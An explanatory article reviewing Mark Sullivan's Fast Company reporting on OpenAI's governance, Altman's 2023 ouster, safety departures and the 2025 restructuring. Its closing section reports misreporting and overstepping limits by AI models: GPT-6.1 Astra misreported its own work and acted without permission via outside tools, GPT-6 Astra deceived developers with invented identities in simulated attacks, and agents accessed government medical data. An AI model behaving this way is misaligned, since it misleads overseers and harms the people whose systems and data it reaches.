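# Mark Sullivan's Fast Company reporting on OpenAI, its leadership and governance

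## Who is Mark Sullivan, and how was the company he covers set up?

Mark Sullivan is a senior writer at Fast Company, an American business magazine. He covers emerging technology, artificial intelligence (AI) and tech policy, and writes for AI Decoded, the magazine's weekly AI newsletter. OpenAI, the San Francisco firm behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is one of the companies he covers most often. He wrote about it in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. He has since written about its products and Altman's public statements.

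Sullivan's articles mix facts he gathered himself, facts other outlets had already published, and his own conclusions. These do not deserve equal trust, so it helps to know what sort of article one is reading. It also helps to know how OpenAI was organised in 2023, because much of what he argued that year depends on who controlled the company.

### Sullivan's career and the kinds of article he writes

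Two former editors of the Harvard Business Review, Alan Webber and Bill Taylor, launched Fast Company in November 1995, according to Fast Company Middle East's *About Us* page. Sullivan joined the magazine in January 2016, about a month after OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory. Before that he wrote for the technology publications VentureBeat, Light Reading, CNET, Wired and PCWorld.

Sullivan's launch reports are short and mostly relay company announcements. His December 2025 Fast Company article, *OpenAI is clapping back at Google’s Gemini 3 with a new GPT-5.2*, compares the new model's test scores with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 led by a wide margin on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks (55.6% to 43.3%), and by a tiny one on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions (92.4% to 91.9%). The claim that it did professional work at expert level rested on GDPval,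 a benchmark OpenAI had built. Sullivan disclosed this but quoted no outside tester. The only opinions he offered were that the model looked like a winner and, in brackets, that benchmark scores need to be considered alongside real-world use. An article like this is good evidence of what OpenAI claimed and when, but weak evidence that the claims were right.

Sullivan's interviews contain more first-hand material but not much more opinion. For Fast Company's *Inside OpenAI's fast-growing Codex*, published in February 2026, he interviewed three people who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the group, product manager Alex Embiricos, and Amelia Glaese, who leads development of the underlying models. The usage figures, including a tripling of weekly users since the start of the year, came from OpenAI. Sullivan also quoted the programmer Peter Steinberger comparing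 Codex with its rival Claude Code, but those remarks came from a podcast, and Sullivan noted that OpenAI had since hired him. Everyone named in the piece therefore worked for OpenAI by the time it ran. The criticism came from unnamed users who complained that the tool froze or got stuck in loops, and Sullivan called those complaints anecdotal.

Sullivan uses AI Decoded to argue his own views. In a December 2025 issue, *OpenAI must adapt to a world where it's no longer invincible*, he wrote that OpenAI was right to move people off shopping and advertising features and back onto ChatGPT itself, and suggested that it might pull staff off its Sora video app too. He took nearly all the facts behind this judgement from other people, and credited them. News of Altman's "code red" memo to staff came from The Information and other outlets, the web traffic shares from the analytics firm SimilarWeb,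 and the description of OpenAI as an "aggregator" (a business that gathers a mass of users first and earns money from them later) from the analyst Ben Thompson.

That is harder with *The return of Sam Altman to OpenAI*, the Fast Company column he wrote in the week of Altman's return. He introduced his explanation of the firing as "based on the reporting I've seen, and on talks with my own sources", but he did not separate the two, and he named none of the sources behind that explanation. He described a large oil painting of the OpenAI logo, by the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, that hung over the first floor of the headquarters, and the column ran with a photograph he had taken. Having been in the building is some evidence of access, but it doesn't show who talked to him about the board.

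### How much of his work concerns OpenAI

Headlines give a rough measure. QOSHE, a website that lists columns by author, has a page for Sullivan (2026) with 50 of his Fast Company headlines, running from 12 November 2025 to the middle of March 2026. That is close to three articles a week. Eight of the headlines name OpenAI and a ninth names only ChatGPT, which makes 18% of the total. Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, also comes to nine. The chipmaker Nvidia has seven, and Google and Apple have four each. (A headline can count twice: the one on GPT-5.2 names both OpenAI and Google.)

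Nine is probably a slight undercount, because an article about Steinberger, who had agreed to sell his AI agent platform OpenClaw to OpenAI, has neither "OpenAI" nor "ChatGPT" in its title. Even so, OpenAI was one of several main subjects over these four months, and Anthropic appeared in just as many headlines.

Most of the nine headlines are about products, and two name Altman. None mentions the board, the nonprofit or the corporate structure. The list begins only a couple of weeks after OpenAI finished changing its structure, when the press had largely stopped covering that dispute, so the headlines don't show that Sullivan had little interest in governance. A count from late 2023 might be quite different.

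### Where to find his articles

Sullivan's original articles appear on fastcompany.com, at least partly behind a subscription. During one spring sale, digital access cost $1.99 a month or $19.99 a year. Fast Company Middle East republishes many of his articles in full, and the author's note at the end is the simplest way to confirm that he wrote a piece.

Fast Company also has a South African edition with its own editor-in-chief, Wesley Diphoko. Diphoko (2023) complained in a November column for the newspaper section Business Report that commercial interests were shaping everything in AI. It is unclear whether his edition carries Sullivan's work. Listings such as QOSHE's are useful only for titles and dates, since a headline, which an editor may well have written, does not show how Sullivan argued or whom he spoke to.

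Other people at Fast Company besides Sullivan cover OpenAI, so bylines matter. When the magazine put OpenAI first on its list of innovative companies in 2023, Harris (2023) wrote the feature in *The World's 50 Most Innovative Companies 2023*. Harris sat in on a meeting of the ChatGPT leadership team that January.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition leaves a lot of room for argument about how much work counts as "most" and who measures it. In 2023, the answers had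 financial consequences, as explained below.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI depended on donations, and these fell short. *Non-profit motives* reports that backers had pledged $1 billion but that, by OpenAI's own account, only about $130 million arrived. The research was also getting more expensive. OpenAI (2019) explained in March of that year that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Donors were not going to give that much. Ordinary investors might supply it, but they would want a return and, normally, a say in how the company was run.

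OpenAI responded by creating a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that person's share of the returns came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

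A cap of 100 times is generous, and it limits investors' returns only if the company becomes enormously valuable. OpenAI reasoned that AGI, if it came, would be worth far more than the company owed its investors, so most of the value would go to the nonprofit. According to *Non-profit motives*, a later rule change let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years if the increases compound. Investors also had no assurance of early payment, because the company could reinvest all its profits until it had created AGI.

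OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. The limited partners' paperwork opened with a large purple box stating that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

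These rules placed little burden on OpenAI in 2019, because it had around 100 people and said it was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by January 2023 Harris counted 375 researchers, engineers and policy specialists at the headquarters. OpenAI had become a consumer technology company, while its legal structure stayed broadly the same. OpenAI (2024) wrote in December of that year that its board was evaluating the structure, and the capped-profit form lasted until 2025.

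### Microsoft's money and the board's power

Microsoft was the largest investor. It pledged $1 billion around the time of the 2019 change and supplied computing through Azure, its cloud service. In early 2023 it invested another $10 billion, which left it with a sizable minority stake (Axios, *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing*, 2023). The stake was in the subsidiary, which answered to the nonprofit.

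Microsoft's licence was also unusual because it covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that a declaration by the board would have ended Microsoft's access. The vagueness of the definition therefore mattered. TechRepublic adds that the two companies may have settled on a cruder test for their contract, defining AGI as a product that generates $100 billion in profits. That test is easier to apply, but earnings are a poor guide to what a machine can do.

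Sullivan briefly described OpenAI's structure in Fast Company in November 2023. He wrote that OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later moved to a for-profit model because it needed capital for computing power, with the nonprofit and its board still in control. This agrees on the main points with what OpenAI had written in 2019, but he left out the cap on returns, the feature that distinguished the company from an ordinary for-profit business. He also called the nonprofit and its board "the controlling shareholder", although the nonprofit controlled the company as its general partner. He attributed a passage about the "for-profit subsidiary" and its duty to the mission to the OpenAI Charter, but the passage comes from a separate page on which OpenAI described its structure. The Charter dates from 2018, a year before there was a subsidiary. None of these slips affects his argument about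 the firing, which depends only on the nonprofit's directors being in charge.

The New York Times, as quoted by Axios, reported that OpenAI's board could govern the capped-profit company and fire its chief executive. In March 2019 the board had eight directors, three of them OpenAI employees and five of them outsiders. Reid Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board, left in March 2023, and the former congressman Will Hurd stepped down later to run for president. By November 2023 the board had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

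A majority of the six-member board was four votes, so the outsiders needed one of the three employees on their side to remove Altman. Microsoft had committed more than $10 billion but had no vote.

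## How did he explain Sam Altman's firing and return in November 2023?

Sullivan attributed the firing to a disagreement between Altman and Sutskever about how to run an AI company. In his account, Sutskever's side won for a weekend, then people with money at stake reversed the result. He published this just after Altman's return, when the board had given the public almost no explanation. Most of what has come out since suggests instead that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped believing what he told them. Sullivan's account of why Altman came back has held up better.

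### From the firing to the return

On Friday 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race. Sutskever invited him to a video call with the board and read out a short statement dismissing him. Fortune (2023) reported that day that the directors had publicly announced their conclusion that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but had given no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his operational job. He quit hours later. Microsoft learned of the plan only moments before the directors carried it out.

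OpenAI then went through two replacement chief executives in four days, as Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI’s CEO* recounts. They were Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. On Monday 20 November, Sutskever changed sides. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he "deeply regrets" his part and would quit unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

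Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out at the time that people were giving conflicting explanations. Sutskever told an all-hands meeting that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity, which sounds like a dispute about safety. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told staff in a memo that the removal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Shear wrote on X that he had checked the reasons before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. He also said he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

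The board had appointed Shear, and the word "specific" does not rule out a more general unease. Still, Sullivan's column mentions neither Shear's denial nor Lightcap's, though both were public before it came out.

### The contrarian argument

In *The return of Sam Altman to OpenAI*, Sullivan suggested that the firing was the flashpoint of a competition between Sutskever's outlook and Altman's. He described Sutskever as more or less the company's spiritual leader, a scientist with little interest in capitalism who wanted slower research and product launches, with safety work at every stage. Altman also acknowledged the risks, but he had run the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and thought like an entrepreneur who wants to get a product out, find its market and grow.

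He based this step partly on his own sources. They appear only in a remark that people at OpenAI spoke reverently about Sutskever, which helps show Sutskever's standing but not why four directors voted as they did.

Others had already described a clash within OpenAI. On the night of the firing, the technology reporter Kara Swisher tweeted that her sources said the profit direction under Altman and the speed of development were at odds with the more cautious nonprofit side. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* collected her posts. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that staff had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. The disagreement was real and Sullivan had good reason to bring it up, but that doesn't prove it caused the firing.

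Sullivan then suggested that DevDay, the 6 November developer conference where Altman presented new models and consumer tools, "may have been" the trigger. Swisher's sources had called it an "inflection moment" several days earlier. Sullivan added that Altman and Brockman spoke to journalists in the press room afterwards, while Sutskever was nowhere to be seen. This looks like his own observation. It is weak evidence, because a chief scientist might skip a press session for many reasons.

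He then turned to how the board lost. Investors began demanding Altman's return on the Friday, and Sullivan cited someone else's report that they were considering legal action. Most employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and Sullivan inferred that their own financial interests were a motive.

Sullivan's inference is reasonable, and he could have strengthened it by noting that the crisis put in doubt a share sale in which employees stood to sell billions of dollars' worth of equity. But signing doesn't prove that this was their motive. The board would not explain itself and the staff could go to work for Microsoft, so many of them might have signed without giving their shares much thought. Altman held no equity in OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) noted that weekend, so Sullivan's description of his worldview as "profit-centric" could apply to his strategy but not directly to his pay.

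Sullivan concluded that the board may have handled the ouster poorly but still had intentions that were "good, and correct". He argued that OpenAI's technology could be catastrophically dangerous in the wrong hands, and that moving fast and breaking things made about as much sense in AI as it would with nuclear weapons. He thought safeguards, such as triggers that detect and shut down destructive uses of a model, should advance alongside the products.

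That is a fair argument for caution, but it justifies the firing only if caution was the directors' reason, and for that Sullivan relied on his first step. Days earlier, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus had made a weaker argument that doesn't need that step. He said that, whatever the board's reasons, it was a bad sign if investors could overpower it so easily. Fortune reported this on 19 November, so Sullivan was not quite as alone as the word "contrarian" suggests. But at least one Fast Company colleague, Jeff Beer, took a different view. According to Semafor, Beer thought Altman's popularity might leave OpenAI's brand stronger than ever.

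### What the column left out or got wrong

Sullivan wrote that Altman's return could mean the defeat of Sutskever's bid for a slower, more cautious OpenAI. He did not mention that Sutskever had by then publicly regretted the firing and joined the calls for the board to resign, so a reader of the column alone would think Sutskever had supported the firing throughout.

Sullivan's account also barely mentions the three outside directors who voted with Sutskever to remove Altman. D'Angelo appears only as a member of the old board who stayed on the new one, and Toner and McCauley do not appear at all. A quarrel between two founders can explain Sutskever's vote, but not the other three.

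The only source Sullivan named on the firing and return was Tristan Louis, chief executive of the cloud computing company Casebook PBC, who blamed OpenAI's convoluted structure for some of the trouble. Louis thought that if OpenAI had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, its charter would have been clearer about how to settle such conflicts, and the argument could have happened behind closed doors. It might have, but Louis runs a PBC himself, and being a PBC does not by itself make a company's chief executive candid with the directors. In an ordinary PBC the shareholders also elect the board, which would have given OpenAI's investors more power over the outcome.

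Some of the factual details are wrong too, beyond the misattributed Charter quotation:

- Sullivan called Summers a former Commerce Secretary, but Summers had been Treasury Secretary.
- He called Taylor the co-chief executive of Salesforce, a post Taylor had left at the start of 2023.
- He wrote that 770 employees, over 90% of the workforce, had signed the letter. Other reports gave about 770 as the whole workforce, with more than 700 signing, so he probably used the total by mistake.

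Sullivan's description of Sutskever as a follower of effective altruism matters more than these slips. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize the risks of advanced AI. Sullivan took it to mean spreading the benefits of AI widely and not performing for investors every quarter, which is closer to OpenAI's Charter than to the movement's ideas.

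Sullivan offered no evidence that Sutskever belonged to the effective altruism movement. The directors with known ties to it were Toner, who had worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and McCauley, who had been a trustee of one of the movement's main charities. Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* had already applied the label to the board while all six directors were still in place, calling them "definitely not Effective Altruists", apparently as a joke. Sullivan seems to have transferred the label from the outside directors to Sutskever.

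### Was OpenAI hiding a breakthrough?

Near the end of his argument, Sullivan wrote that OpenAI might have made more progress towards general AI than it had said publicly, and noted that he had suggested the same on Monday, 20 November. If so, he wrote, the whole affair would appear in a "new, and scarier, light". He cited no source for this suggestion in the column.

Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reported that rumours of a major advance had spread widely in the days before Altman's firing. On 16 November, Altman told an audience at an Asia-Pacific summit event that he had recently been in the room for another big step forward. Within days of the firing, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). However, a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had received no such letter and that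 research progress played no part in the decision.

By July 2024 Q* had become "Strawberry", an effort to build models that plan ahead and work through problems in several steps. The first product of that work was o1, released in September 2024, which uses more computing power while answering a question. Sullivan was therefore right that OpenAI was doing important research it had not described in public.

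He was wrong if he meant that general AI was close in November 2023. OpenAI had a five-level scale for progress towards AGI, with chatbots at level 1 and systems that can reason at level 2. In July 2024, eight months after the firing, its leaders told staff that the company's systems were still at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Axios. OpenAI had less reason to understate its progress to its own employees than to outsiders.

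### What the people involved said later

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The summary attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The lawyers also found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary contradicts nearly every point of Sullivan's explanation, which centred on the pace of development. However, readers cannot check it against the full review, which OpenAI did not release, and the new board announced Altman's return as a director on the day the summary was published.

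Toner gave the other side in May 2024, in her first long interview about the affair, accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty, Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune. For example, she said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told it before launching ChatGPT. She also said that two executives came to the directors in October 2023 with their own experiences of Altman, backed by screenshots. Because this was before DevDay, the conference is unlikely to have triggered the firing, although it might have strengthened the resolve of directors already close to a decision.

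Toner and OpenAI had reason to contradict each other, but they agree that the problem was trust. They differ on whether safety was also involved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a 2025 book excerpt in which Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described how the distrust built up. Two of her examples are lapses of honesty about safety. In one, Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. In the other, he wrongly said that the legal department had cleared a release without safety testing.

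For a while, it was disputed who had collected the evidence. In March 2024, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a report that Murati and Sutskever had both been major sources for the board, which Murati strongly denied. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said that most of its screenshots came from Murati and that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He also called the board's process rushed and the directors inexperienced, which matches Sullivan's view of how the affair was handled.

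Sutskever later defended his role when he testified at the trial. The AI Report's *Ilya Sutskever Defends Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster During Testimony*, which relays coverage by Wired, quotes him saying "I didn't want it to be destroyed" and treats this as his reason for removing Altman. The quote would explain equally well why he changed sides, since by that Monday the company was close to losing its staff.

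Sullivan portrayed Sutskever as wanting slower research. The evidence that fits this portrait least well comes from an extract of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, published by The Atlantic and quoted on Slashdot. In it, people familiar with Sutskever's thinking said he believed Altman's behaviour was doing damage by slowing research down and making sound decisions about safety impossible.

### From a clash of outlooks to dishonesty

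Sullivan's account changed over time. In January 2025, in Fast Company's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed*, he wrote that the board had cited trust issues and concerns over Altman's handling of safety. He repeated Toner's two examples and no longer described a contest between founders. He combined explanations from two different dates, since the board's 2023 announcement had mentioned candour but not safety. By May 2025 he wrote that the board had ousted Altman for dishonesty.

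Sullivan again attributed Altman's return to employees and venture capitalists with a financial interest. He also guessed that two of Altman's friends, the investor Ron Conway and the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky, might have helped to rally them. He based this on a footnote in which Altman thanked both men and wrote that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without them.

The two explanations of the firing are partly compatible. A director who worries about dangerous AI has more cause for alarm when a chief executive misreports a safety check than a travel budget, so differences over risk may well have made Altman's conduct look worse. But the explanations differ on whether Altman would have kept his job if he had been open with the board. The directors would still have removed him if their main objection was that he moved too fast, but if it was his dishonesty, a candid Altman could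 have held DevDay and launched his products without being fired. Shear's remark that the board supported commercialisation supports the dishonesty explanation, as do Toner's account and Sutskever's memo.

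## What did he make of the safety departures and the new corporate structure?

Sullivan seems to have written little about the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. In May 2025, in his fullest comment on the company's governance after the firing, he argued that the need for capital had drawn OpenAI away from its nonprofit mission and that a new legal form would do little to ease worries about safety. He was right about the need for capital, but he paid less attention to the powers the nonprofit would keep, which two state attorneys general later spelled out.

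### The departures of 2024

Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Jan Leike resigned within hours. They led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Fast Company's main report on Leike's resignation, *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*, is by Chris Morris, not Sullivan. Leike wrote on X that OpenAI had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Morris noticed that Leike's name was missing from the November 2023 staff letter supporting Altman.

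Outside reporting supports the complaint about computing power. When OpenAI launched the team, it promised the group 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Morris asked what had become of that pledge. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2024) found that OpenAI never gave the team the promised resources.

Bloomberg reported the same week that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Altman responded to Leike on X, writing "He's right" and that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month he announced a new safety committee with himself in charge, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) in Fortune. Leike took almost the same job at Anthropic.

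More people left OpenAI over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half the staff working on the long-term risks of AI had gone. The Decoder reported his figures as about 16 remaining out of 30, and included the co-founder John Schulman among those who had left. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. These numbers come from one former employee, and they don't show that everyone left because of safety concerns.

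Searches turn up no 2024 article by Sullivan on the safety departures or the new corporate structure. He may have written one, since his original articles are partly behind Fast Company's paywall. But his May 2025 article is about whether Altman takes safety seriously enough, and it doesn't mention the departures either, although they would have been some of his best evidence.

### The May 2025 article

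In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit sell its controlling shares to the for-profit side, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #54*. It dropped that plan on 5 May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the nonprofit would stay in control, and that he said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the offices of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and no longer cap investors' returns.

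Sullivan's article came out the next day under the headline "OpenAI's nonprofit mission fades further into the rearview". Fast Company's South African edition republished it as *OpenAI Transitions to a Public Benefit Company*.

His argument starts with scaling. In 2019, he wrote, OpenAI discovered that its models got predictably better as it added data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* set out the pattern formally, the same year OpenAI released GPT-3, which was 100 times larger than GPT-2. A company that can estimate how much better its next model will be has a strong case for investment. It also needs investors more and more, because each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last. This part of the article holds up well and agrees with what OpenAI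 said in 2019, though the chronology is slightly off. Sullivan mentioned Microsoft's investment after GPT-3, but Microsoft had pledged its first $1 billion before either GPT-3 or the paper came out.

Sullivan then wrote that dropping the cap on profits, which he had left out of his November 2023 column, was a condition of OpenAI's last two funding rounds. He added that SoftBank, the Japanese group leading the latest and largest round, had required a new corporate structure by the end of 2025. He gave no source for either claim.

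Sullivan called the announcement "no big surprise", which was fair for the removal of the profit cap. But OpenAI had spent months planning to end the nonprofit's control, so its decision to keep that control was more surprising. Sullivan mentioned the abandoned plan in only one sentence, in brackets.

Sullivan wrote that the key worry about Altman was that OpenAI might pursue superintelligent AI without adequately testing its models or reducing their risks. He wrote that the new structure "likely won't do much to quiet those concerns". He supported this with a statement from Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the announcement "effectively a commitment to maintain the status quo". Weissman said the nonprofit had "done nothing discernible in the past" to restrain the business, so there was no reason to expect it to start.

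So the forecast that little would change is Weissman's, though Sullivan clearly thought it worth repeating. Sullivan himself predicted, more narrowly, that OpenAI would continue releasing models "at a rapid clip" and would keep the technical details of its best ones secret.

Weissman's claim about the past was too strong, because the nonprofit's directors had fired Altman, the chief executive. Sullivan mentioned the firing a few paragraphs later without pointing out the conflict. Weissman could reply that Altman was back within days, so any restraint was brief.

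Sullivan added that the board was now "filled with people more aligned with the CEO's goals". He named no directors and offered no evidence, so this looks like an inference. It is plausible because Altman returned only once the board had agreed to change. But D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, was still a director.

The article shows no sign of new interviews. Its quotations come from Taylor's blog post and Weissman's statement, and it gives no source for its claim that employees came to see Altman as the person who could turn research into profit. It usefully explains why OpenAI was changing, but adds little that readers could not have found elsewhere.

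### Would a public benefit corporation have helped?

In November 2023 Sullivan quoted Tristan Louis saying that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have let OpenAI settle its quarrel in private. Eighteen months later OpenAI was adopting that form, but Sullivan did not return to Louis's argument or explain what a PBC's directors have to do. The two articles don't contradict each other, since Louis was talking about handling disputes and Sullivan about safety, but a reader of both might wonder why the structure Louis had offered as a remedy was now a disappointment.

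Part of the answer is that the duty is weak. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight a PBC's directors must give the public purpose when it conflicts with shareholders' returns. Directors who released a model early to please investors could say that they had considered the mission and decided the release served it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so in most PBCs enforcement depends on people who may profit when the mission is neglected. Those who sue generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them.

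A PBC charter also would not have removed the pressure from investors and staff that, in Sullivan's account, brought Altman back. Once returns have no cap, investors have even more to lose if a board removes a chief executive they like. This is a stronger objection to the new structure than any Sullivan made, and it follows from his two articles.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

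Sullivan had expected Microsoft to approve the new structure ("why wouldn't it?"), and it did, but it won a concession in the October agreement. The nonprofit's board had previously decided alone whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but now an independent panel of experts had to verify any such declaration.

Sullivan was right that ending the cap mattered. The cap favoured the nonprofit only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, while a 26% stake gives it about a quarter of whatever the company is worth. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which restores some of what it gave up. It is better off under the new structure if OpenAI does moderately well, but probably worse off if AGI produces vast wealth, the case its founders cared about most.

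Some critics went further. In Claims Journal (2026), a scholar of nonprofits noted that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. Fortune (2026) described the restructuring as handing almost three-quarters of the nonprofit's control to investors and employees. The missing word is weak evidence that OpenAI's aims changed, because the new wording matches the purpose it had been stating publicly for years. Fortune's description confuses ownership with control, since the foundation owns only about a quarter of the shares but alone appoints the company's directors.

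That right was among the conditions under which the attorneys general of Delaware and California let the restructuring go ahead. The conditions that bear most on Sullivan's worry are these:

- The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
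- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

The rule on safety questions is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a PBC because it removes the balancing of interests. The power to halt a release is the kind of restraint Weissman thought the nonprofit would never exercise. That power belongs to the committee Altman announced in May 2024 and initially led. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

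Weissman's "status quo" therefore fairly describes who was in charge, but it understates how much else changed. The nonprofit lost its claim on the largest profits and its sole say over AGI. In exchange, it got written powers over safety, with two state governments watching. Sullivan could not have known these terms in May, but he knew that the attorneys general had already made OpenAI change course once, and he might have asked what else they would demand.

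The powers could still have little effect. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so most of the foundation's directors were supervising decisions they had made at the company. If Sullivan was right that the directors shared Altman's goals, they would seldom want to overrule him.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission. OpenAI answered that Musk, who owned a competing AI company, was trying to slow it down. "Both claims may be correct," Sullivan wrote in the May 2025 article. This is a sensible point, because a rival can sue for selfish reasons and still be right about the facts.

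In May 2026 a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said substantial evidence supported it. She dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). The jury answered only questions about timing on its verdict form and did not rule on the allegations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) pointed out, so the trial did not settle whether Musk was right.

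The time limit was three years and Musk filed in August 2024, so the jurors in effect thought he knew or should have known what he was complaining about by the summer of 2021. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in 2019. A finding about what Musk knew by 2021 cannot show whether the 2025 restructuring was faithful to the mission.

Both sides nevertheless talked as if more had been decided. The Daily Journal reported that William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but a late filing doesn't prove anything about motive. Musk announced an appeal and insisted that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, which the verdict doesn't support either. The case doesn't strengthen or weaken Sullivan's remark.

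### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A better test of his worry about safety came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) broke the news in The Wall Street Journal. The model was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. It was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a phrase Ray (2026) used in the headline of a report for TheWrap.

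OpenAI ran the tests, disliked the results and held the model back, even though doing so was expensive. This is evidence against the fear that the company under Altman would push ahead without adequate testing. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news broke a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considered whether OpenAI was advertising how powerful its technology had become, but thought this less likely because investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety concerns.

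Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a good decision, but the worry remains, because the model it fell short of, GPT-6 Astra, was already on sale and was itself troubling. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had invented identities to deceive software developers. Jackson also listed OpenAI's repeated failures to keep its models secure inside the company, and its delay in telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

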